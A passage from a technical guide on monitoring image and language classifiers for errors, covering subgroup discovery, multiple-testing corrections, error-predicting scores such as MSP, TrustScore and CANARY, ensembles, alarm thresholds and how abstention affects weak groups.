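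The attribute that mattered depended on the task. Age bands produced the largest gap on retinal images, 18 percentage points in balanced accuracy, while a lesion's location on the body produced a 50-point gap on skin images. The team also gave the predicted groups to five existing training methods on each of three datasets. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was the strongest method on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%.

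CAPRA audits only the attributes that someone labeled in the calibration set, so it would miss the chest-drain problem unless chest drains were labeled. Clustering might find the problem even if no one had thought of it.

### Plausible descriptions that turn out to be wrong

A slice is useful only if the model also does badly on other inputs that fit the slice's description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on the object.

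| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---:|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Slices from Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The number of displayed images that matched a description was almost uncorrelated with whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick the failures out of a larger group. For example, the detector may fail on all twenty photographs of giraffes behind trees in a slice but find most other giraffes behind trees. The three students who saw each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

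### Groups that the search misses

If a model's error rates differ between two groups, their features must differ too, but clustering may divide the data by something else. For example, blond men made up only 14% of their cluster when GEORGE used the face classifier's own features, but 93% when it used features from a network pretrained on other images. On the other datasets, GEORGE worked better with the classifier's own features. It therefore makes sense to try several sets of features, including some from outside the monitored model.

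Having too few errors is a separate obstacle. The *k*-means procedure above required more than 100 images in a cluster, so it could not isolate a subgroup with only 50 members in the validation set.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) simulated how often a search confirms one real group with a higher error rate, given about 75 or 80 examples for discovery and the same number for confirmation. When the error rate was 40% outside the group and 55% inside it, the procedure succeeded less than 10% of the time. An 80% success rate required a difference of about 36 percentage points. Each group contained half of the examples, so a rare group would be even harder to confirm. Finding no such group in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

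### False discoveries among thousands of slices

A search over many slices will find some that look weak by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in every slice, and each slice has 100 validation examples. A slice will contain 10 errors on average and has a 4.0% chance of containing 16 or more. Sixteen errors would therefore count as significant in a single test at the usual 5% level.

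HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations. With that many slices, about 146 would pass this test by chance. The worst slice would probably contain about 22 errors, giving it an error rate more than twice the true one. These expected counts hold even if the slices overlap.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of slices, which keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%. The last column below shows how much harder this makes it to detect a slice with a true error rate of 20%.

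| Slices tested | False discoveries at 16 errors | Errors required after correction | Chance of detecting the 20% slice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.04 | 16 | 87% |
| 102 | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| 3,666 | 146 | 25 | 13% |

A short list of well-chosen hypotheses therefore has a statistical advantage over an exhaustive search. Increasing the data to 400 examples per slice also helps, raising the chance of detecting the weak slice among 3,666 to above 90%.

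The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *r* for which

$$p_{(r)} \le 0.10\,\frac{r}{L}$$

and keeps the first *r* slices. If 40 of the 3,666 slices have p-values of at most 0.0011, all 40 pass. Chance alone would produce about 4 p-values that small, so about 10% of the discoveries are likely to be false. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to depend on one another only in certain ways.

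Retesting slices on fresh data is a further safeguard, but the retest also has to allow for the number of slices tested. If all 146 slices that had 16 or more errors by chance were retested on 100 new examples each, about 6 would again have 16 or more errors.

Repantis and colleagues give an example from an audit of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about long documents. In the discovery data, 20 of 34 question properties showed a difference in error rates of at least 10 percentage points. One passed an ordinary significance test (p = 0.008) but failed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because multiplying its p-value by 34 gives 0.28. Its difference of 36 points shrank to 5 in the held-out data.

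They also propose their own procedure, JANUS, which shuffles each property among the examples to measure how large a difference chance produces. When they shuffled the errors so that no real pattern existed, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials on these questions, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same check on held-out data. Benjamini–Hochberg with the held-out check is therefore the better default.

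### Putting a confirmed group to use

Once a group passes these checks, the first step is to build a test set for it. This means writing down the rule for membership and applying it to new inputs without looking at the model's answers, so that the set includes successes as well as failures. Sohoni and colleagues point out that if a skin-cancer model uses a single decision threshold, chosen to reach a target recall overall, its recall on the biopsied group would be much lower. Testing that group separately reveals this before deployment. It can also show whether letting the model abstain at low confidence affects the group more than others.

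Another option is to train a classifier to detect members of the group. In the invented deployment, suppose this detector flags 90% of the hidden subgroup and 1% of other inputs, regardless of whether the model is right. It would raise 1,890 alarms a day and catch about 370 errors, for a recall of 27% and a precision of 20%, compared with 1.4% precision for random alarms. The active learning that Zhang and colleagues used on comments is one way to train such a detector with few labels.

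A detector for such a group works only if it can recognize members without knowing the right answer. It can see that a patient has no chest drain, but that is also true of nearly every healthy patient, so it would flag most inputs. Detecting undrained collapsed lungs would be more useful, but that is the task at which the original model failed. The builder would need a second disease model with enough undrained cases in its training data.

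Developers can also use these groups to improve the monitored model, by collecting more examples from them or giving existing examples more weight in training. GEORGE trains a new model to reduce the loss on the worst cluster instead of the average loss. This raised accuracy on the worst subgroup of birds from 63.3% to 76.2%. For faces, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, or to 87.3% with clusters from the pretrained features. There was no clear improvement on skin lesions. After GH-ESD identified bicycles partly hidden by people as a weak group, Zhang and colleagues gave such images more weight while retraining a detector. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all bicycle photographs.

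After retraining, the builder has to repeat the search on the new model's errors. Validation data collected before deployment contain only the groups that existed then, so finding groups that appear later requires labelling samples of live traffic.

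## Choosing scores that predict errors

A detector built for one weak group covers only that group. To catch errors in groups that nobody has found yet, a monitor needs a general score that tends to be higher when the model's answer is wrong. A builder can compare such scores by their AUROC on labelled, ordinary inputs, which measures how well each score separates the model's wrong answers from its right ones.

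### Results on ordinary test images

Detectors that are equally good at spotting foreign images can differ enormously on this test. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, collected 56 versions of one image network, ResNet-50, that differed only in how their developers had trained them on ImageNet. They ran 21 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on each version and measured error ranking separately from OOD detection. These are the average AUROCs for three of the detectors:

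| Detector | Wrong answers vs right answers | Foreign images vs right answers | Foreign images vs wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM, which checks statistics of the features at several layers of the network, separates foreign images from ordinary ones about as well as the other scores do, but it ranks the network's errors no better than chance. This is useful in a pure OOD detector, because GRAM doesn't flag hard ordinary photographs as foreign, but it makes GRAM useless for predicting errors. MSP often fails to separate the network's errors from foreign images, which lowers its results on OOD benchmarks but makes it suitable for monitoring errors.

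How a network was trained also affects how well its scores predict errors. Krumpl and colleagues studied networks trained with CutMix or with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. They found that detectors separated foreign images about equally well from images the networks classified correctly and from images they misclassified. This suggests that those networks' scores are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Li and colleagues similarly found that a CutMix classifier was worse than a standard one at ranking its own errors. A score that worked on one version of a model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

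In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) also varied the network, comparing 22 scores on four collections of small images with a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a pretrained vision transformer. They trained VGG-13 in three ways. The first was normal training with a separate output that estimates confidence. The second mixed the true label into the network's answer when its estimated confidence was low. The third let the network abstain for a fixed reward. For each setting, they identified the scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one.

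On ordinary test images, the best scores were MSP, GEN (a generalized form of entropy) and, on VGG-13, the trained confidence outputs. On foreign images, the best scores depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training data. The energy score did well on VGG-13 when the foreign images were similar to the training data, but distance-based scores performed best as the images became less similar. On the transformer, scores based on reconstruction or on leftover feature variation often performed best.

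The tests did not correct for the large number of pairwise comparisons. A correction would enlarge the leading groups without removing any score, so MSP would remain in them, but some of the excluded scores may be just as good.

Both studies measured errors on clean test data, and both support starting with a score based on the classifier's own probabilities. Calibration adjusts those probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It typically leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so it is unlikely to improve the ranking.

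### What MSP ignores at a given input

MSP still misses confident errors, and the mathematics shows what kind of information could help. Let $w_k$ be the weights that the final layer uses to turn the features into the logit for class *k*, and let *m* be the class the network predicts. The gradient of MSP with respect to the features is

$$\nabla p_m = p_m\Big(w_m - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)$$

A small change δ in the features alters the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by roughly the dot product of δ with the gradient of MSP, so MSP stays the same to first order if δ is perpendicular to that gradient. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that the transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so at any input a small step in any of 767 independent directions leaves MSP almost unchanged.

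A classifier with logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 93.62%. If the features change so that the dog logit rises by 0.1 and the truck logit falls by 0.27, MSP falls only to 93.54%. The change in features may affect whether "cat" is right, but it barely changes MSP.

This result holds only near a given input, because the gradient points in a different direction at other inputs and a large step can change MSP a lot. It also applies to any smooth score that reduces 768 features to one number, including Mahalanobis distance, so it gives no reason to replace MSP with another single score. It does give a reason to look for a second score that responds to different directions, although Shin and Kim note that this property is necessary but not sufficient. Most of the 767 directions may have nothing to do with errors.

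### Comparing the answer with labelled neighbours

One source of extra information is the labels of nearby training examples. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turn them into a number called the trust score, or TrustScore. For each class, they first discard a fraction of the training examples that lie in sparse regions, since these may be outliers. They then take the ratio

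$$\text{TrustScore}(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

If a classifier answers "cat" for an input that lies 2 units from the nearest cat and 1 unit from the nearest dog, the prediction's TrustScore is 1/2, or 0.5. A score below 1 is a warning because the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one. The method needs labelled examples but no examples of errors, and it works with any classifier, even one whose internals are hidden.

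Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small datasets with a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. It identified wrong answers with higher precision than the classifier's own confidence did. On handwritten digits, this advantage shrank as they trained the network to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets, the score gave little or no improvement, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Computing the score from different layers of the network made little difference.

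Their theorem has a similar limit. Under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a low enough TrustScore means that the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. But that classifier is sometimes wrong too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score predicts errors. The score also fails when an input lies among examples of the wrong class. If the features of a collapsed lung without a chest drain resemble those of healthy lungs, and the model labels it healthy, the score will be high even though the label is wrong.

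### Training a predictor on the model's answers

A more direct approach is to train a second network to predict when the first is wrong. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) proposes training it to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, rather than a label of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which the paper also tried. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) uses the same target because the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can be high even for errors.

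If a classifier assigns a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for truck, its MSP is 0.80 but its true-class probability is 0.15. The two are equal when the answer is right, but when it is wrong the true-class probability cannot exceed 1/2, because the predicted class has at least as much probability. With *K* classes, the answer must therefore be right if the true-class probability is above 1/2, must be wrong if it is below 1/*K*, and can be either in between.

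Nobody knows the true class at deployment, so the 2019 paper trains a network called ConfidNet to estimate its probability. ConfidNet passes the classifier's features through a few layers that output a number between 0 and 1. Changing the classifier would change its answers, so ConfidNet gets its own copy of the feature extractor, which training can adjust. This could let it recover a difference that the classifier's features have lost, which a predictor limited to those features could not do. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making the added network deeper did not improve it.

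The hard part is getting enough errors to train the predictor, since a network makes few on its own training data. Using the true-class probability as the target helps a little, because a correct answer with a probability of 0.55 is also informative. But the target is close to 1 for most training images, so a predictor could match it fairly well by always outputting a value near 1.

Labelled data that the classifier has not trained on are a better source of examples for the predictor. In the invented deployment, a random sample of 5,000 inputs would contain about 70 errors, about 20 of them from the hidden subgroup. If the builder keeps half the sample for testing, the predictor has about 10 subgroup errors to learn from and will mostly learn about the other errors. Once someone has identified the subgroup, labelling 250 of its members would supply about 100 errors and 150 right answers.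 The predictor needs both, because with errors alone it would learn to recognize the subgroup and not which of its members the classifier gets wrong.

In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison, trained confidence outputs were among the best scores on VGG-13, but MSP often was too. A trained predictor is therefore most attractive when the builder has many labelled errors of the kind they want to detect, and less attractive as a general replacement for MSP.

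### CANARY: adding a distance to MSP

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, looks for confident answers whose features are unusual for the predicted class. It needs no further training of the network and no examples of foreign inputs. It works as follows:

1. Take the features of the training images that the classifier gets right. Find the 512 directions in which they vary most and remove them. On ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual of 256 numbers per image.
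2. Compute the same residual for a new input. Measure its distance to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance to a percentile by comparing it with correctly classified validation images. The result, $s_r$, is the share of them with a larger distance, so it is low for unusual inputs. Convert MSP in the same way to get $s_m$, which is low for unconfident answers.
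4. Combine the two with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

A low *S* is a sign of an error. Shin and Kim choose the weight that best ranks errors on clean validation images. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and, for two convolutional networks, 0.80 (ConvNeXt-B) and 0.70 (EfficientNet-B4).

These weights determine how much the distance can change an input's rank. With a weight of 0.95, an input with an MSP at the 60th percentile and a distance larger than that of 99% of correctly classified images gets the same combined score as an input with a median distance and an MSP at the 49th percentile. With a weight of 0.70, the equivalent MSP is at the 11th percentile. On ViT-B/16, therefore, even a very unusual residual lowers an input's rank only slightly.

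Shin and Kim chose the design by testing combinations of ways to compute the residual, measure distance and select images for comparison. On ViT-B/16, distance to the predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than distance to the whole training set when each was used alone, but only about 0.2 points higher when each was combined with MSP. They conclude that such distances mostly measure how well the classes separate, which MSP already reflects. They kept the class-by-class comparison because it performed better on photographs that are difficult for classifiers. They chose nearest neighbours over a fitted Gaussian because the residuals are nearly Gaussian in some networks and have much heavier tails in others.

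Removing the main directions matters less than the explanation for it suggests. Varying the number of directions removed, from none to 90% of the features, changed the combined AUROC by at most 0.0021. The paper argues that the combination with MSP makes the redundant directions harmless. That is plausible, and it means a builder could probably skip the step with little loss of accuracy.

### CANARY on shifted images

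Shin and Kim tested the scores on 77 sets of shifted ImageNet pictures. Seventy-five of the sets cover 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. The table gives each score's average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. SIRC is an earlier method that combines softmax confidence with a feature measurement, here the size of the residual over all classes.

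| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Deep nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.53 or 0.73 | 0.68 or 0.76 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| SIRC | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

(For nearest neighbours on the last two networks, the paper's overall average disagrees with the average of its results for each type of shift, so the table shows both.)

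Mahalanobis distance predicts errors fairly well on ConvNeXt-B but is worse than guessing on ViT-B/16, where wrong answers tend to have more ordinary features than right ones. A distance score that works on one network may therefore not work on another. Performance also depends on the images. With the same ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.800 on ObjectNet, a collection of images of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

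On ViT-B/16, CANARY's AUROC was only 0.0008 higher than MSP's before rounding, which means 8 more correctly ordered pairs in every 10,000. The gain was larger where MSP was weaker. On two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning, MSP had clean-data AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865, and CANARY raised the average AUROC on shifted images by 0.0008 and 0.0042 respectively. The biggest improvement in the main tests was on EfficientNet-B4 with ImageNet-R, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

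The better argument for CANARY is that it rarely does worse than MSP. Across 385 combinations of network and image set, spanning five networks, its AUROC was below MSP's in only six, by at most 0.0002. TrustScore's AUROC fell as much as 0.133 below MSP's, and SIRC's as much as 0.039. But on damaged CIFAR-100 images, fDBD, which measures how close the features are to the boundary between classes, had a higher average AUROC than CANARY on both networks tested.

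All of these averages come from shifted images, so they are only indirect evidence about errors on ordinary inputs. Noise can push an image's features away from those of correctly classified images, and a distance score can detect that change. Misclassified photographs that haven't been altered may not have such distant features. The clean-data results of Krumpl and colleagues and of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier are closer to the problem of embedded inputs, but neither study included CANARY.

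Shin and Kim say that their method cannot detect a confident error if the input is typical of the wrong class. Such an input is close to correctly classified examples of the predicted class and has a high MSP, so it looks correct on both parts of the score. Many embedded inputs are like this, including the collapsed lung that resembles a healthy one. Detecting them requires information from outside these features.

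### A good average can hide a missed group

Like overall recall, overall AUROC can hide complete failure on one group. Suppose that in the invented deployment a score ranks the 990 errors outside the hidden subgroup above right answers 95% of the time, but ranks the subgroup's 400 errors no better than chance. The overall AUROC is

$$\frac{990}{1390}\times 0.95 + \frac{400}{1390}\times 0.50 = 0.82$$

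An overall AUROC of 0.854 is close to the values that MSP reaches in the published comparisons, but a score with that AUROC can still miss a whole group. A method that raises overall AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 may improve error detection in the group a great deal or not at all. The builder has to compute the AUROC for each known group, comparing the group's errors both with right answers in general and with right answers inside the group. A score that is high for every member of the group passes the first comparison even though it can't separate the group's errors from its right answers.

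### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble brings in outside information by asking several separately trained networks the same question. In the simplest version, one model gives the answer, a second model checks it, and the monitor raises an alarm when they disagree. Its performance follows directly from how often they make the same mistake:

$$\text{recall} = 1 - P(\text{checker gives the same wrong answer} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

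$$\text{false positive rate} = P(\text{checker wrong} \mid \text{model right})$$

Two networks that start from different random weights will often disagree about a smudged or ambiguous picture, so the checker can catch many one-off errors. It is much less useful when both networks are wrong for the same reason. If both learned from the training data to treat a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, both will tend to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain.

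Suppose a checker repeats 20% of the scattered errors in the invented deployment but 90% of the subgroup's errors, so it catches 792 of the 990 scattered errors and 40 of the 400 subgroup errors. Its recall is 60% overall but only 10% on the subgroup. If the repeated errors have a cause shared by every network trained on those data, adding a hundred more of these networks would leave the subgroup's recall at 10%. It would also add false alarms if any single disagreement raises an alarm. Ten checkers that each err independently on 1% of the inputs the model gets right would together flag nearly 10% of those inputs.

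The choice of checkers therefore matters more than how many there are. A checker is more likely to avoid the model's mistakes if it was trained on another hospital's data, uses a different kind of pretraining or receives an additional measurement, such as a second view of the chest. For the drain problem, the builder could train the checker on X-rays with the drains masked out. None of the three large comparisons above included an ensemble, so the builder should measure the repeat rate by running the checker on the model's labelled errors and counting how many in each group the checker gets wrong in the same way.

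### Matching the score to the errors

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a sensible starting point because it needs no extra computation and does well on clean data. A second score is worth adding if it raises recall on the important groups at the same false-alarm rate. If the failing inputs are typical of the wrong class, labelled errors or a checker that uses different information from the model are most likely to catch them.

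| Score | Data needed | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None beyond the trained classifier | Answers where the classifier is torn between classes | Confident errors |
| Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours | Training features | Inputs with unusual features, on some networks | Errors on inputs with ordinary features |
| TrustScore | Labelled training examples | Answers that conflict with the labels of nearby examples | Inputs that lie among examples of the wrong class |
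| Trained predictor such as ConfidNet | Labelled inputs, including many errors of the relevant kinds | Errors that resemble those it learned from | Kinds of error that were rare or absent in its training |
| CANARY | Labelled training and validation examples | Unconfident answers, and some confident ones with features unusual for the predicted class | Confident errors typical of the wrong class |
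| Disagreement in an ensemble | Separately trained models, ideally with different data or inputs | One-off errors, and errors whose cause the models do not share | Errors that all the models make |

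## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding when the model should abstain

A monitor needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. The threshold determines how much work reviewers have and how many errors get past them. It also influences which groups those errors affect, because a threshold that works well on average may catch almost none of the errors in a hidden subgroup.

### One day of alarms

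If the anomaly score in the hypothetical deployment does not distinguish the hidden subgroup from other inputs, flagging 1% of all inputs raises 1,000 alarms a day and catches only 4 of the subgroup's 400 errors.

Suppose the builder replaces it with an error predictor, whose threshold produces these alarms:

| | Inputs per day | Share flagged | Alarms per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 98,610 | 1% | 986 |
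| Subgroup errors | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Other errors | 990 | 52% | 515 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.5% | 1,541 |

Precision is 36% and recall is 40%, compared with 1.4% and 1% for the anomaly score. Recall on the subgroup is only 10% (second row). The subgroup accounts for 360 of the 835 errors that still get through, so its share of the uncaught errors has risen from 29% to 43%.

### Review capacity and costs

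The simplest way to set a threshold is to base it on how many cases people can review. If a team can review 500 of the 100,000 inputs that arrive each day, the builder picks the score that 0.5% of recent inputs exceeded. This method needs no labels, but the builder has to reset the threshold as traffic changes, and the method doesn't account for how useful an alarm is.

Another option is to cap the false positive rate. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own security filter for language models, uses the threshold with the best F1 score among those that flag at most 1% of harmless inputs. Operators had reported that people start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly this rate. In the invented deployment, a 1% rate means 986 false alarms a day, so the tolerable rate depends on traffic volume.

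A threshold can also come from costs. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *p* the probability that the model's answer is wrong. If reviewers correct every error they receive, staying silent costs *pM* on average and raising an alarm costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The alarm is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should flag every input with more than about a 2% chance of error.

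A builder who doesn't trust the probabilities can apply the same reasoning to counts. Suppose a lower threshold makes the error predictor flag 5% of correct answers, 20% of subgroup errors and 75% of other errors. It now raises about 5,750 alarms a day, with a precision of 14%. The additional alarms contain 268 errors and 3,944 correct answers, or about 15 false alarms per error, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The overall precision of 14% equals about 6 false alarms per error, which understates how many false alarms the lower threshold adds for each extra error it catches.

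*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that costs are often hard to specify. It instead favours fixing the share of cases the model must answer and minimizing errors among those.

None of these rules can make up for probabilities that are wrong within a group. The model has a 40% chance of answering incorrectly on an input from the hidden subgroup, so a predictor that identified the subgroup and assigned its members this probability would flag all 1,000 of them at the 2% cut-off. The predictor in the table misses most of the subgroup's errors because it scores them much like correct answers.

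### Thresholds without examples of the failure

A builder often has to set the alarm threshold before seeing the failures it should catch, but benchmarks tend to avoid this problem. For example, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems trained by reinforcement learning, reports the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, and finding that threshold requires the anomalies' scores.

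*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measured how much such knowledge matters. The set-up resembled Guérin and colleagues' 54 scenarios, with four monitoring scores for each classifier and nine threats, such as new classes or adversarial attacks. The researchers tuned each threshold on ordinary images, either alone or with examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. They then tested it on fresh ordinary images and fresh examples of the threat.

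Thresholds tuned on ordinary images and the actual threat worked best. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the thresholds worse, and once those were included, adding the actual threat made no significant difference. Without examples of the actual threat, tuning on ordinary images alone worked best. In the example that the researchers examined closely, including a variety of threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers. Some of the threats were imperceptible but still caused errors, while others looked strange but caused none.

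The quantity to maximize also needs care. In 116 of 864 trials, the threshold with the best F1 score on the tuning set rejected every test image. This can happen when errors dominate the tuning set. If 80% of its answers are wrong, flagging everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. The researchers tried two remedies, rebalancing the tuning set and maximizing the g-mean instead:

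$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

The g-mean is zero for a monitor that flags everything. Setting the threshold by rebalanced F1 gave higher recall, while setting it by the g-mean gave fewer false alarms. Both did better on these balanced measures than the common rule of letting 95% of correct answers through.

Neither the g-mean nor F1 is a safe default for rare failures. The g-mean ignores how rare errors are, so the error predictor's lower threshold scores better on it (0.75 against 0.63 for the higher threshold), even though the lower threshold produces 5,750 alarms a day. The higher threshold scores better on F1 (0.38 against 0.23). Neither measure accounts for how much harm a missed error does.

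All nine threats were new or altered images, so the results apply only indirectly to hidden subgroups. Knowing the threat is equivalent to having labelled examples from the subgroup, which is a reason to search for subgroups the model handles badly before setting the threshold.

### When abstaining leaves the weakest group behind

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how abstaining at low confidence affects groups within the data. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right label, and defined a group for each combination of label and cue. On every dataset, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more. The group with the lowest initial accuracy fared differently:

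| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other support device | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Rises in places, falls in others |
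| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, the worst group was typically blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The more confident the model was about a photograph in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

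Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when its answer is wrong. For two classes, they define confidence as half the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A confidence of 0 is an even guess, 1 corresponds to an MSP of 88%, and 2 to 98%. At a threshold τ, the model answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. If *P* is the distribution of margins in a group, the group's accuracy is

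$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau)}{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau) + P(\text{margin} \le -\tau)}$$

Raising τ removes the unsure answers in the middle and leaves the two tails, so accuracy among the remaining answers depends on which tail contains more of them. Suppose three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2.33, 0.25 and −0.25. The first two groups have the same error rates as the invented deployment. Each cell gives accuracy, with coverage in brackets.

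| Threshold τ | Mean 2.33 (ordinary inputs) | Mean 0.25 (hidden subgroup) | Mean −0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99.0% (100%) | 60% (100%) | 40% (100%) |
| 1 | 99.95% (91%) | 68% (33%) | 32% (33%) |
| 2 | over 99.99% (63%) | 77% (5%) | 23% (5%) |

The last column behaves like CelebA. More than half of the group's answers are wrong, and the wrong answers reach higher confidence than the right ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy if it starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below. The theorem doesn't cover the mixed results on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the worst group's accuracy starts above 50% but the group has a long tail of confident errors.

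A group can also gain accuracy but get less than its share of the benefit. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare the classifier with a hypothetical one that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. On the worst group, the real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference. The error predictor in the invented deployment has the same fault. If the model abstains whenever the predictor raises an alarm, it withholds 1% of all right answers and 40% of all wrong ones. If those rates were the same in every group, the subgroup's accuracy would rise from 60% to 71%. But the predictor catches only 10% of the subgroup's errors, so accuracy there rises only to 62%.

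Replacing softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the answer varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, gave similar results. Training with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss instead of the average loss, helped much more. After this training, the groups had similar accuracy and margin distributions, and accuracy in the worst group improved as the model abstained more, at a rate close to the reference. Accuracy dropped in two MultiNLI groups at very low coverage, but 17 of the 20 most confident examples the researchers inspected there had wrong labels.

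Group DRO needs group labels for the training data, so it helps a hidden subgroup only after someone has found it, or when clusters serve as the labels, as in GEORGE.

### Uneven abstention and the choice of score

A group's error rate can look low because the model declines to answer most of its members, so a fair test also reports each group's coverage. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) reports both for three models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. It sets one threshold to answer about 80% of images and compares two confidence scores, the highest logit and its lead over the second highest.

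On Waterbirds, using the lead left the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using the highest logit instead reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points. Swapping the backgrounds showed that the lead depended partly on whether the bird and background matched. On NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in six kinds of setting, the highest logit was a poor choice because it raised the worst setting's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points and reduced the coverage gap by at most 4.3 points.

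Adding random noise to a score also makes abstention more even across groups, since a purely random score treats all groups alike. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the highest logit with the lead plus noise. On NICO++, for one of the three models, a version of the noisy score did at least as well as the highest logit on both coverage gap and error rate. A builder who finds a score that abstains more evenly should run this check before adopting it.

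### A threshold for each group

If the groups are known, each can have its own threshold. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. For each group, their method looks for the most permissive threshold that keeps an upper confidence bound on the error rate within a budget. When the mix of groups shifted moderately, using a single threshold for all groups exceeded a 10% error budget in up to 47% of trials.

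With separate thresholds, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials on one set of questions, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the single threshold. On a harder set, these models either abstained on everything or still exceeded the budget in some group.

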